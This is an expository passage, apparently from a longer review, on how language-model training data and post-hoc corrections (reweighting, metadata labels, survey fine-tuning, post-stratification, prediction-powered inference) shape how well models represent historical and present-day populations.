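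This is more likely to come from talkie's chat training than from a predominance of mid-nineteenth-century text in its data. To avoid modern examples of conversation, Levine and colleagues made the first set of examples from old reference books, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. The four title pages they show date from 1859 to 1914. Breen says that the base model covers the 1920s perfectly well, and that the manuals moved the chat version closer to the late Victorian period.

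Research on modern models supports this explanation. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the year models assume it is, both by asking for it directly and by testing verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model should give "was" a higher probability than "will", and the first year for which the present or future tense is more probable shows where the model's present begins. Across 13 base models, that first year was on average only 0.85 years from the end of the training data. This makes sense because people write about most years after they have begun, so the past tense dominates for all but the last few.

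Direct questions gave a different result. Base versions of the open model OLMo 2, whose data ended in 2023, gave answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016, and assigned only about 5 per cent probability to the year they named. After the first stage of post-training they consistently answered 2023, the most common year in that stage's examples. Breen's median therefore probably reflects talkie's chat training more than its corpus. Researchers could check this by giving talkie's base model the verb-tense test.

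The style of talkie's writing also suggests a later date than 1860. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues asked it for passages from particular years between 1831 and 1930, and had another model estimate when each was written. On average, the estimates were about 13 years too late for the chat version and about 30 years too late for the base model. They attribute this to the larger amount of text from the later decades.

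A current model's facts can likewise be older than the date its verb tenses imply. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 to find which month's versions each model predicted best. RedPajama, an open model, had a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in its training data, yet it predicted the versions from 2019 best. Its verb tenses implied a present that began in 2021.

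A model's knowledge can be older than its stated cut-off date because new crawls contain old text. Recent Common Crawl releases include many old copies of Wikipedia articles, often on other websites, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. A model with a stated cut-off date of 2023 may therefore give the old version of a tax rule that changed in 2021.

### Modern models that imitate the past

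Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1910 is easier than training a vintage one. But when van Adrichem and colleagues stated a different year in the prompt, the model's answer to a direct question changed 94.6 per cent of the time, while the year implied by its verb tense changed only 1.7 per cent of the time. According to *Time Machine Experiments*, such a prompt also doesn't reliably remove knowledge of later events.

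Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested whether modern models can write in the style of the past. They asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A model trained to date texts placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century, and giving GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one didn't help. The researchers also measured how much the distribution of estimated dates differed from that for real passages, with 0 meaning the two were identical. GPT-4o scored 0.31 with one example, while a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 scored 0.006.

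Further training helped a great deal. A version of GPT-4o mini trained on about two thousand passages from the period scored 0.002. People were harder to fool. In a second experiment, experts saw four answers to the same question and were asked to pick the one from a real book of the period. They chose the real one 56 per cent of the time and the answer from a specially trained GPT-4o mini 30 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have given each answer about 25 per cent.

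By 2026 the best commercial models could match the style of a date from a prompt alone. In the *Chronologic* tests, the dating model usually placed passages by GPT-6 Astra within about four years of the requested date. But the passages were less convincing as the work of a particular kind of writer, such as an American fashion journalist of the 1870s. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 on these tasks, on a scale where real passages average 90. Models overused "thee" and "thou" in the dialogue of nineteenth-century novels and exaggerated women's piety.

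These exaggerations resemble reporting bias. People who write about the Victorians today tend to mention how they differed from us, just as parents tend to mention a carrot's colour when it is unusual. A model that has learned from such descriptions would exaggerate the differences. Nobody has tested this explanation, and post-training that rewards vivid writing could have the same effect.

Vintage models have a different weakness. The chat version of talkie is a much smaller model and follows instructions poorly, so it scored only 32.9 on the same writing tasks. Talkie did better when the researchers looked only at probabilities. They compared its base model with a twin that Levine and colleagues had trained on FineWeb, using the same design and amount of computation. On questions with missing phrases or sentences, talkie's base model gave the real text a higher probability than the wrong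 answers 39.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for its twin.

The twins differ mainly in their training text, so this is good evidence that the text changed the probabilities. But some of the wrong answers were in modern prose, and the modern twin would assign a higher probability to that style. The test therefore partly measures familiarity with old prose rather than knowledge of the period. The modern twin did better on ordinary tests of knowledge, and excluding questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 only halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and the range of subjects in old books account for some of the rest.

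### Who got into print

The Polish model is an unusually clear example of selection passing from a library into a model. Before 1918 printers could end the Polish word for "station", and many words like it, in either "-cya" or "-cja". Poland was then divided between three empires, and printers' habits differed between them. In Kocur's corpus, the "-cja" spelling accounts for 52 per cent of cases in print from the Russian Empire, 24 per cent in print from Austria-Hungary and 7 per cent in print from Germany. Kraków was in Austria-Hungary, and so were the publishers of 62 per cent of the scanned documents. Across the whole corpus, "-cja" accounts for 28 per cent of cases.

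Kocur's largest model used "-cja" 27 per cent of the time, almost the same as its corpus, though the margin of error is about 15 points either way. If the corpus had taken equal numbers of these words from Russian and Austrian print and none from German print, its figure would have been 38 per cent. A model that matched that figure would have given a different impression of how Poles spelled, even though the same texts had been printed. Reweighting could correct this bias, because the Russian and Austrian empires both left plenty of text.

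Correcting for people who left no text is harder. Breen asked talkie 70 times about its profession, age and place of residence. The answers overwhelmingly described men, often living in London, and included physicians, journalists, gentlemen and compositors (typesetters). Breen notes that these are the kinds of well-off, literate people who were publishing in English at the time. We would expect this pattern if sex and social position affected who got into print, as in McMilin's account of pronouns and dates.

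The result is only suggestive. The manuals used in the chat training may have pushed the answers towards gentlemen, as they probably pushed the year towards 1860. Asking for a profession also favours men, since fewer women of the period would have described themselves by one. Breen did not compare the answers with a count of authors in the corpus. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, a later experiment, Breen cautions that a surprising reply to "Who are you?" does not confirm a stable identity. A better test would have the base model complete many different first-person sentences, then compare the speakers with the authors in the corpus and with a census.

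The same caution applies to the prejudice these models reproduce. Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports an analysis by Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack that found serious historical distortions in talkie, and its headline calls the model racist and sexist. Kocur's Polish model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in about 12 per cent of its continuations of neutral prompts. Kocur read 32 of these mentions, and three were prejudiced. Even a precise rate would measure the prejudice that editors were willing to print, which may differ from how prejudiced their readers were.

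A vintage model can therefore show what was common in the print of a period, and what changes when a developer adds or removes a source. Better scores on current tests would not make it representative of people outside that print record. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues took the correct answers in *Chronologic* from 187 old texts, and sought out books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and works published in Bombay and Tokyo. But they acknowledge that published writing disproportionately reflects the experience of elites. Checking whether a model represents people chosen at random from the streets of 1850 would require a very different test.

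Breen proposes training chat versions on other records, such as Old Bailey transcripts, or building simulated people from wills, parish registers and account books. Such records would add many people who never published anything, but they are also selective. A maid accused of stealing spoons appears in the Old Bailey's records because someone took her to court and a shorthand writer recorded her defence. The records contain nothing about a neighbouring maid whom nobody accused.

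## Experiments that change the training data

If a group has written too little of a corpus, the simplest remedy is to count its documents more heavily. Reweighting gives each document a weight equal to its group's target share of the corpus divided by the group's actual share.

Suppose a corpus contains 950 documents from group A and 50 from group B, and a developer wants the two groups to count equally. Each A document gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each B document gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. Developers usually apply such weights by changing how often they sample each document. A training run of 1,000 documents would then include each B document about ten times and leave out nearly half of the A documents.

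### What reweighting costs

Half of any average now rests on 50 documents, which makes it less precise. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted documents that would give the same precision. If w is a document's weight, then

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,263, so the effective sample size is about 190. A lower target of 25 per cent for group B would give about 540. The formula assumes that opinions vary by about the same amount in both groups. It is only a rough guide for language models, which can apply what they learn from one group's documents to another's.

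Reweighting mainly changes answers to prompts that don't specify the group. Suppose 40 per cent of A's documents support some policy, against 80 per cent of B's. For a prompt that names neither group, reweighting raises the share in favour from 42 to 60 per cent. If the prompt names group B, the right figure for the text is 80 per cent with or without the weights, though extra weight may help the model learn it.

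Reweighting can't help a group with no documents, and it can make an estimate worse if a group's few writers are untypical. Suppose only 30 per cent of the people in group B support the policy, although 80 per cent of its documents do, and A's documents match the views of its people. If the groups are the same size, true support is 35 per cent. The original corpus gives 42 per cent and the reweighted one gives 60. As the recoverability condition implies, the weights are right only if, within each group, people's views don't affect whether their writing gets into the corpus.

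### Even shares for languages

Developers can seldom reweight by age or education, because few web pages identify their author. They can reweight by language, and for years they have done so with temperature sampling. If p is a language's share of the corpus, its share of training is

q = p^(1/τ) / Σ p^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all languages and τ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the shares unchanged, and higher values bring them closer together. The multilingual models listed by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, used values from 1.43 to 3.33.

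In mC4, English has 92,000 times as much text as Yorùbá. Sampling at a temperature of 3.33 reduces that ratio to about 31. But Chung, Constant and colleagues calculated in *UniMax* (2023) that this setting would repeat the text of the smallest languages more than 100 times in a trillion-token run. In their experiments, the largest models overfitted, getting better at predicting the repeated Yorùbá text but worse at predicting new Yorùbá text. Smaller models overfitted only after longer training, so earlier researchers may have missed the problem.

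UniMax, an alternative to temperature sampling, divides training equally between languages but limits how often any text can repeat. When a language reaches the limit, the rest of its share goes to the others. On questions written by native speakers of nine languages, UniMax beat temperature sampling at all three model sizes tested. Cutting English from 47.7 per cent of training to 1 per cent lowered the largest model's score on English questions by only about one point, probably because the model learned useful things from the other languages.

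Giving every language an equal share of the training data gives more weight to each speaker of a smaller language. If one language has 300,000 speakers and another has 300 million, each speaker of the first counts a thousand times as much. Chung and colleagues raise this problem and suggest exploring methods that account for the number of speakers. Temperature sampling doesn't do this either, since it bases each language's share on the amount of text.

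More recent work casts doubt on how much balancing helps. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models on English and between 25 and 400 other languages. English always made up 40 per cent of the 100 billion tokens. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, adding more of them hardly affected the loss on any group of languages. When they were sampled at a temperature of 3.3, which gives smaller languages a larger share, the loss rose by up to 0.1. The researchers attribute this to the noisy text of the smallest languages, which temperature sampling repeats most often. However, they report averages over groups of languages, which could hide gains for the smallest ones.

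The absolute amount of text seemed to matter more than its share. In a separate test with smaller models and 30 languages, Foroutan and colleagues kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English until it made up 60 per cent of the total. Performance in the other languages did not fall, though it did when the total was fixed and English took up more than about 40 per cent of it, displacing their text. The researchers advise developers to spend money on collecting and cleaning text in small languages before spending it on elaborate balancing.

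Held-out text comes from the same kind of corpus as the training text, so a lower loss doesn't mean that a model represents a language's speakers. For many small languages, that corpus consists mostly of sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

### Mixtures chosen for test scores

Developers also decide how much to take from each source, such as books, code or web pages. An influential method from 2023, described by Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, chooses these shares automatically. It first trains a small reference model on the original mixture. It then trains a second small model while repeatedly raising the weight of sources on which that model lags furthest behind the reference. In symbols, the method looks for

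min over θ, max over α of Σ αᵢ [Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(reference)],

where θ stands for the second model's parameters, αᵢ for the weight of source i and Lᵢ for the average loss on that source. The large model then trains on the average of the weights that the method tried along the way.

Xie and colleagues used models of 280 million parameters to set each source's share of the training data for a model of 8 billion, which added 8 per cent to the computation. When they applied the method to the 22 sources of The Pile, some of the shares changed drastically.

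| Source | Original share | New share |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl pages | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| Pages linked on Reddit | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| One collection of books | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Biomedical articles | 10.7% | 0.5% |

The large model's accuracy on five sets of questions and completion tasks was on average 6.5 points higher than that of a model trained on the original mixture, and it reached that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. It also predicted text from every source better, including sources whose share had fallen.

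These shares aren't estimates of what a representative corpus would contain. When the researchers used small models (1 billion parameters), the method gave the largest increase to pages linked on Reddit instead of Common Crawl pages. They suggest that several mixtures may be about equally good for this purpose. But how representative a corpus is depends heavily on whether most of its text comes from the general web or from pages that Reddit users liked.

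Later researchers questioned whether such methods work reliably. According to *Aioli* (2024), earlier methods did worse than stratified sampling, a simple baseline that fixes each source's share in advance, on at least one of six datasets. Their perplexity, a measure derived from cross-entropy, was up to 6.9 points higher, and so worse. Chen and colleagues also report in their survey that equal shares, or shares proportional to the amount of text, remain strong baselines.

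*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach, which the developers of Olmo 3 used. The approach is to train many models of only 30 million parameters on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and choose the mixture with the best prediction. The choice must also respect a limit on repetition, because the mixture with the best prediction may call for more text than a source has. With 64 categories of text, models of 1 billion parameters trained on the chosen mixture did about 12 per cent better than models trained on a mixture proportional to the amount of text in each category, and needed a third as much training to reach the same performance.

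Performance here means the probability a model assigns to the correct answers in 52 sets of tasks in mathematics, programming and common sense. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) similarly ranks mixtures by benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and code. If a diary of ordinary days doesn't improve a model's results on any of these, nothing in the method favors keeping it. The gains show that mixtures affect what models can do, but they aren't evidence that a model's answers have moved closer to any population's.

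A developer could use the same method with a different target, such as how closely a model's answers match those of a national survey. The formula would favour the sources whose writers gave answers closest to the survey's. However, a mixture might match the survey because its errors cancel out, so the developer would also need to check it on questions not used to choose it.

### Putting a label on each document

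Reweighting sets one balance for every user. Metadata conditioning instead lets each user choose a kind of text, by training the model with a label in front of every document. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, describe a simple version called MeCo:

1. The developer keeps the address of the website each document came from, which most web corpora already record.
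2. For the first 90 per cent of training, the developer puts that address before the text. Only the text counts towards the loss, so the model learns to use the address but not to predict it.
3. For the last 10 per cent, the developer leaves the addresses out, so that the model also works without them.
4. A user who wants a certain kind of answer puts a suitable address before the prompt.

Without a label, a predictor has to infer the source from the words of the prompt. A label supplies that information directly.

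The idea is older than MeCo. *CTRL* (2019) presented a 1.63-billion-parameter model from Salesforce, trained with codes for the source, date or task. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) used labels such as "year: 2014" to separate facts that were true at different times. For comparison, it also trained a second model on the same text without the year.

MeCo's main purpose was to make training more efficient. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens with addresses did as well on ten tests as one trained on 240 billion tokens without them. But when the test prompts had no addresses, leaving out the last step of training lowered the average score from 56.7 to 50.3 per cent.

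The addresses also gave users some control. On one set of common-sense questions, the model answered 60.9 per cent correctly after the address of a trivia site and 53.6 per cent after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address made toxic text less likely. Even invented addresses helped, so the model must have learned something from the words in them. But when Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string during training, the model's average score on ordinary tests was the same. Showing the model which documents belonged together was apparently enough for efficient training.

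Developers have since used labels to train much larger models. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), each training example was preceded by labels for its content type, language, subject and source. The stated aim was also to make training more efficient.

### When labels fail to help

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* that the benefit depends on the prompt. They tested this with artificial languages whose rules they knew in full. Five hidden choices, each with two options, determined the grammar of a text. The researchers put labels for none, some or all of these choices before half of the training texts. They then gave the models the beginning of a text without labels and checked whether the continuation was grammatical.

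| Choices labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The models trained with many labels were worse at inferring the grammar from a few words, but they caught up when given longer prompts. Real languages have no such neat set of rules, but the result suggests a risk for users who type a short question without a label. A model that had relied on labels to tell Nigerian from American text might be worse at recognising an unlabelled Nigerian question.

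Experiments on real text support part of this. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. Those trained with full web addresses scored 47.8 per cent on average when the prompt included five examples, compared with 46.7 for ordinary training. Without examples, the scores were almost equal, at 46.9 and 46.7. Labels for quality or topic did not speed up training, though topic labels helped steer what the model wrote. The researchers also tried MeCo's recipe but could not reproduce its gain, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

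A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that labels for quality and topic did help if they were detailed enough. A score rounded to one of three levels made no difference, but one about ten times finer worked nearly as well as the address. Combining the two brought no further gain by the end of training. *Beyond URLs* also points out that the end of an address often summarises the page, which makes the text easier to predict. Faster progress in training is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned more about who writes what.

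### Whether a label can stand for a population

Users who want to know what Kenyans think would need a label that represents Kenyans. A newspaper's web address represents what its editors published, and a country label represents whatever pages from that country a crawler kept. Label names can also mislead. According to *BOLD* (2021), CTRL's "Opinion" label comes from a single Reddit forum where people post views for others to challenge, so it doesn't represent the opinions of the public or of Reddit users as a whole.

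Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) report the most direct test of place labels in *MAPLE*. They trained models on English-language news with the address, country and continent before each article. Then they asked the models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. For 1,700 pairs of countries and questions, they checked whether changing the country in the prompt moved the model's preference towards the right answer for both countries.

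The larger model, with 3 billion parameters, passed this test 24.1 per cent of the time. An otherwise identical model trained without labels passed 21.4 per cent of the time when its prompts also gave the country. Most of the success therefore came from naming the country in the prompt, and training with labels added less than three points. For a model of 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8 and 6.0 per cent. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance in training could explain part of these small differences.

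When Mukherjee and colleagues left one continent's news out of training, the model became worse at predicting news from there, and no label they supplied made up for the missing text. They also found that the address alone provided most of the labels' benefit in predicting text. An address identifies the publication as well as the country, so the model may partly have learned how each newspaper writes.

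The label-trained model with 3 billion parameters also gained 8.4 points on international opinion questions. This result is the most relevant to populations, but the score counts correct choices and doesn't measure whether the model reproduced how much people in a country disagree. The gain on a second test of values was not statistically significant. Mukherjee and colleagues warn against using place labels as a proxy for an individual's identity or values.

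More detailed labels would help only as far as they describe the writers. If every page gave its author's age, education and home town, a user could ask for text by older people from Kisumu who don't have a degree. But the model would still learn about these people only from the few who write online, and many authors would have good reason not to publish those details.

### Writing down what people leave out

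Weights and labels take little computation because both reuse existing text. Most web corpora already include the web addresses used as labels. But labels can take a lot of computation if a model has to write them. When Gao and colleagues had a model generate a topic for every document, it took about 1,500 GPU hours, roughly as much as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model.

Collecting new text costs more because people have to produce it, but it can supply what nobody had written. Better instructions make it cheaper. In the caption experiment described earlier, new instructions raised the number of captions with a negation from 2 to 52 in 100. At those rates, getting a million captions with a negation would take about 1.9 million new captions instead of 50 million, or about $190,000 instead of $5 million at an assumed 10 cents per caption. Developers would have to pay again for other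 kinds of information people leave out, unless models can apply what they learn from one kind to another.

The evidence on such transfer is mixed. Training on recorded choices improved predictions in logical reasoning, even though the data included no logical reasoning tasks, but training on stories based on survey records did not consistently improve models' estimates even for the same surveys. Language skill seems to transfer fairly well. Foroutan and colleagues found that English helped models learn Slavic languages about as much as Russian did, as long as English made up no more than half of the training text, and that combining the two worked best. Knowledge of places seems to transfer less well, since news from three continents did not replace news from the fourth.

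None of these experiments tests whether training on one kind of everyday experience improves a model's estimates about other kinds. To test this, researchers could pay people to record every journey they make for a month, including the safe ones, and train a model on the records. They could then check whether its estimates improve only for journeys or also for meals, visits to the doctor and evenings at home. If only the estimates for journeys improved, developers would need to collect separate records for each part of life.

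## Experiments that correct a trained model's answers

Most people who use a language model can't change its training data. Suppose one of them wants to know what share of a country's adults support some policy, but the model's answer mostly reflects the views of the graduates who wrote the text it learned from. The easiest correction is to combine the model's answers differently, without changing the model.

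### Averaging by population shares

Post-stratification means estimating an answer for each group separately, then averaging the estimates, weighted by each group's true share of the population. The age correction for the online forum, described earlier, is an example.

Suppose the model estimates support at 70 per cent among graduates and 40 per cent among other adults. If graduates wrote 80 per cent of the relevant text, an answer weighted by each group's share of the text will be 64 per cent. But graduates make up 35 per cent of the country's adults, so the post-stratified answer is 0.35 × 70 + 0.65 × 40, or 50.5 per cent. Reweighting the documents would aim at the same figure but would require retraining the model.

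Like reweighting, post-stratification fails if the people who write aren't typical of their group. If only 30 per cent of all non-graduates support the policy, true support is 44 per cent. Post-stratification can't recover this figure, because a census counts non-graduates but doesn't record their opinions.

Users can get the group estimates by having the model play individual members of each group or by asking it directly how a group's answers would divide. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found that asking directly was more accurate and much cheaper, and that the errors were easier to anticipate. Averaging doesn't repair poor group estimates. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, cites a study by Gordon and colleagues that post-stratified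 simulated respondents and found that this left the remaining errors in the distribution of their answers unchanged.

### The Xbox election polls

The best-known success of post-stratification with an unrepresentative sample came from polling people, not models. For *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (2015), Wang, Rothschild and colleagues conducted 750,148 interviews with 345,858 Xbox users during the 45 days before the 2012 American presidential election. Men were 93 per cent of the sample but 47 per cent of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 were 65 per cent of the sample but 19 per cent of the electorate. The unadjusted answers suggested that Mitt Romney, who lost the election, would win in a landslide.

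The researchers divided voters into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. The cells averaged about two respondents each, too few to rely on each cell's own result, so the researchers used multilevel regression, which estimates a sparse cell partly from similar cells with more respondents. They then weighted the cells using 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters. The day before the election, their estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote differed from the result by 0.6 percentage points. For women aged 65 or over, whom an Xbox poll might be expected to miss, they estimated his share at 49.5 per cent, against 48.5 in the 2012 exit poll.

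Adjusting for party and past vote probably removed much of the bias. Among Republicans who had voted for John McCain in 2008, owning an Xbox may have had little to do with whom someone supported in 2012. Adjusting for age and sex alone would have been riskier. Gelman, Goel and colleagues found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that events in the 2012 campaign changed who answered polls more than they changed how people meant to vote.

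Few other opinions depend so heavily on things that pollsters can ask about and count. Bit by Bit's *Non-probability samples* gives volunteering as an example of where post-stratification fails. People who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys, so a survey will overestimate volunteering even after the adjustment.

### Fine-tuning on survey results

Another approach is to improve the group estimates by fine-tuning, that is, training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The earlier experiment with stories about survey participants gave mixed results, but those models had to work out percentages from individual cases. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on the percentages themselves in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*.

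Their collection, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew polls, with the answers of 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners or people on low incomes. For each question and group, training minimises

Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)],

where p(a) is the share of the group that chose answer a and q(a) is the model's probability for it. The minimum is at q = p, just as in pretraining, but p now comes from a survey designed to represent the public instead of from whatever people wrote.

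The researchers tested the models with about 500 Pew questions on other topics and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the distance between Llama 3 70B's answers and people's answers. This distance depends on how far probability has to move along the ordered answers to match people's, as in Santurkar and colleagues' score.

| | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
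|---|---|---|
| Even split between answers | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt, no fine-tuning | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32 to 42 per cent compared with the best prompt across the four models tested. It also helped with groups that were not in the training data. For a smaller model, it closed 45 per cent of the gap between prompting and a human sample for four age groups, although the model had not trained on any age groups. The researchers estimate that with 25 times as much survey data, one of their models would reach a distance of about 0.07, still more than twice the human figure.

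Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied almost the same method to the World Values Survey in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They trained seven models on 46 countries and 150 questions, then tested them on other countries and other questions. As a control, they replaced the country in the prompt with a random one. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B Instruct on eight African countries that were not in its fine-tuning data. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

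| | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.650 | 0.589 |
| Fine-tuned, random country in prompt | 0.826 | 0.751 |
| Fine-tuned, right country in prompt | 0.881 | 0.783 |

About four fifths of the improvement therefore remained when the prompt named a random country. The model had mostly learned how people in general divide over such questions, and to a lesser extent how answers differ between countries. Both before and after fine-tuning, every model's answers varied less between countries than people's answers do.

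Part of the improvement also came from undoing the effects of post-training. Averaged over all the tests, the base version of the same model scored 0.765 without fine-tuning, and the post-trained version scored 0.613. After fine-tuning, the base version scored 0.812 and the post-trained version 0.823. The order of the answers still mattered. Shuffling them lowered the score of 0.881 in the table to 0.820, about the same drop as naming a random country caused.

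Fine-tuning can also bring the differences between groups closer to reality. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) used the European Social Survey to study how simulated answers shift when details such as education or place of residence are changed in a person's profile. On questions left out of training, fine-tuning reduced the error in these shifts by about a third compared with prompting.

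Transfer has limits, however. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used models fine-tuned on SubPOP to estimate how many calories Americans consume in a day, and the models were off by 181 per cent. That question asks people to list what they ate, whereas SubPOP contains multiple-choice questions about opinions.

A good match on each question also doesn't make the simulated people realistic. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compared whole sets of answers from uncorrected models with those of real respondents. No model covered the range of real people as well as a second sample of 100 people did. The models did worse than even a baseline that ignored all links between questions. A user who wants to know how many people support both lower taxes and more public spending needs those links.

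### Measuring the error on a small sample

A user who can interview some people can measure the model's error and subtract it from the model's estimate. Statisticians published this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, although for averages it closely resembles a method that survey researchers have used for decades.

The user needs a large file, such as census records, that gives people's characteristics but not their opinions. The user also needs a much smaller survey that records both. The model predicts an answer for everyone in both. Let N be the number of people in the file, n the number surveyed, f(X) the prediction for a person with characteristics X, and Y a surveyed person's real answer. The estimate is

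(λ/N) Σ f(X) + (1/n) Σ [Y − λ f(X)],

where the first sum runs over the file and the second over the survey. The weight λ says how far to rely on the model, from 0 (ignore it) to 1.

Suppose the user surveys 100 adults about the policy that 44 per cent of all adults support. By chance, 40 are graduates instead of the expected 35. If support in each group matches the true rates, 28 graduates and 18 others will say yes, so the survey alone gives 46 per cent. The model predicts 70 per cent support among graduates and 40 per cent among everyone else, which averages 52 per cent for these 100 people, 6 points above the survey result. Subtracting 6 points from the model's average for the whole population, 50.5 per cent, gives 44.5 per cent. This is close to the true figure because the survey corrects most of the model's error, and using the model's predictions removes most of the effect of the extra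 graduates.

How many interviews this saves depends on the variance of the estimate, which is approximately

λ² Var[f(X)] / N + Var[Y − λ f(X)] / n.

With millions of people in the file, the first term is negligible, so the method is more precise than a plain survey if the model's errors vary less from person to person than people's answers do. A model that is 20 points too high for everyone can still help, because the survey corrects a constant error. There is no gain in precision if the model predicts the same answer for everyone, even if that prediction equals the true average.

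When λ is 1 and the predictions are on the right scale, a survey of n people is about as precise as an ordinary survey of n / (1 − R²) people, where R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions explain. An R² of 0.1 therefore improves precision about as much as interviewing 11 per cent more people. Halving the number of interviews without losing precision would require an R² of 0.5.

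These results hold only if the surveyed people represent the target population, after any weighting for how the survey chose them. If opponents of the policy tend to refuse interviews, the corrected figure will be wrong too. The large file must also describe the same population and define characteristics such as education the same way the survey does.

The correction requires predictions from a model that was not trained on the same interviews. A model fine-tuned on those 100 people's interviews would probably predict their answers better than other people's, so the user would underestimate its error. Krsteski and colleagues tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest when they used 200 for fine-tuning and the rest for correction.

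### How many interviews it saves

So far the savings are modest. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, applied the method to 83 questions from two American surveys, one on opinions and one on health. Their large file, from the American Community Survey, had over three million records. The gains below are averages, expressed as the number of extra interviews an ordinary survey would have needed to be equally precise.

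| Source of predictions | Health questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical models trained on earlier surveys | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

A gain of 12.2 per cent means about 11 per cent fewer people could give the same precision. The gains were uneven, reaching roughly 35 per cent for people's ratings of their own health. Census characteristics predict most political opinions much less well.

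Language models did relatively better when there was little earlier data. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people's answers, so it could help with a question that no earlier survey had asked.

Krsteski and colleagues report a much larger improvement, but most of it came from the human sample. On one question about diet and two about opinions, estimates from four ways of generating answers with models had average errors of 35 to 86 per cent of the true value. Correcting them with 100 people's answers reduced the average errors to 3 to 5 per cent. The best values of λ averaged only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 for the three questions, so the corrected estimates were close to what the 100 people alone would have given. Precision improved by 1 to 7 per cent on average, with a maximum of 14 per cent on the diet question.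 Setting λ to 1 made the estimates much less precise than using no model.

A researcher can save more by choosing how to divide interviews among the questions. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, give more respondents to questions on which the model is less informative. If all questions cost the same and matter equally, the number of respondents for each should be proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after the best use of the model's predictions. They estimate this variance for a new question from the wording of older ones.

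On two American datasets, this method needed 10 to 11 per cent fewer human answers to match the precision of an ordinary survey. Correction without the reallocation reduced the squared error by only 3.6 and 1.5 per cent. For 40 of the 133 questions in a 2024 election survey, the best weight for the model was zero. The model often predicted the same answer for nearly everyone on questions about their vote, Ukraine or Gaza.

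All these tests used language models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may further reduce the number of respondents needed. But an ordinary statistical model can sometimes reduce it far more than any of the tested language models did. Kim estimated how many people in 14 groups of Koreans, defined by sex and age, used services such as YouTube. Multilevel regression on 100 respondents was as accurate as taking each group's own average from about 384 respondents.

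### Testing the corrected answers

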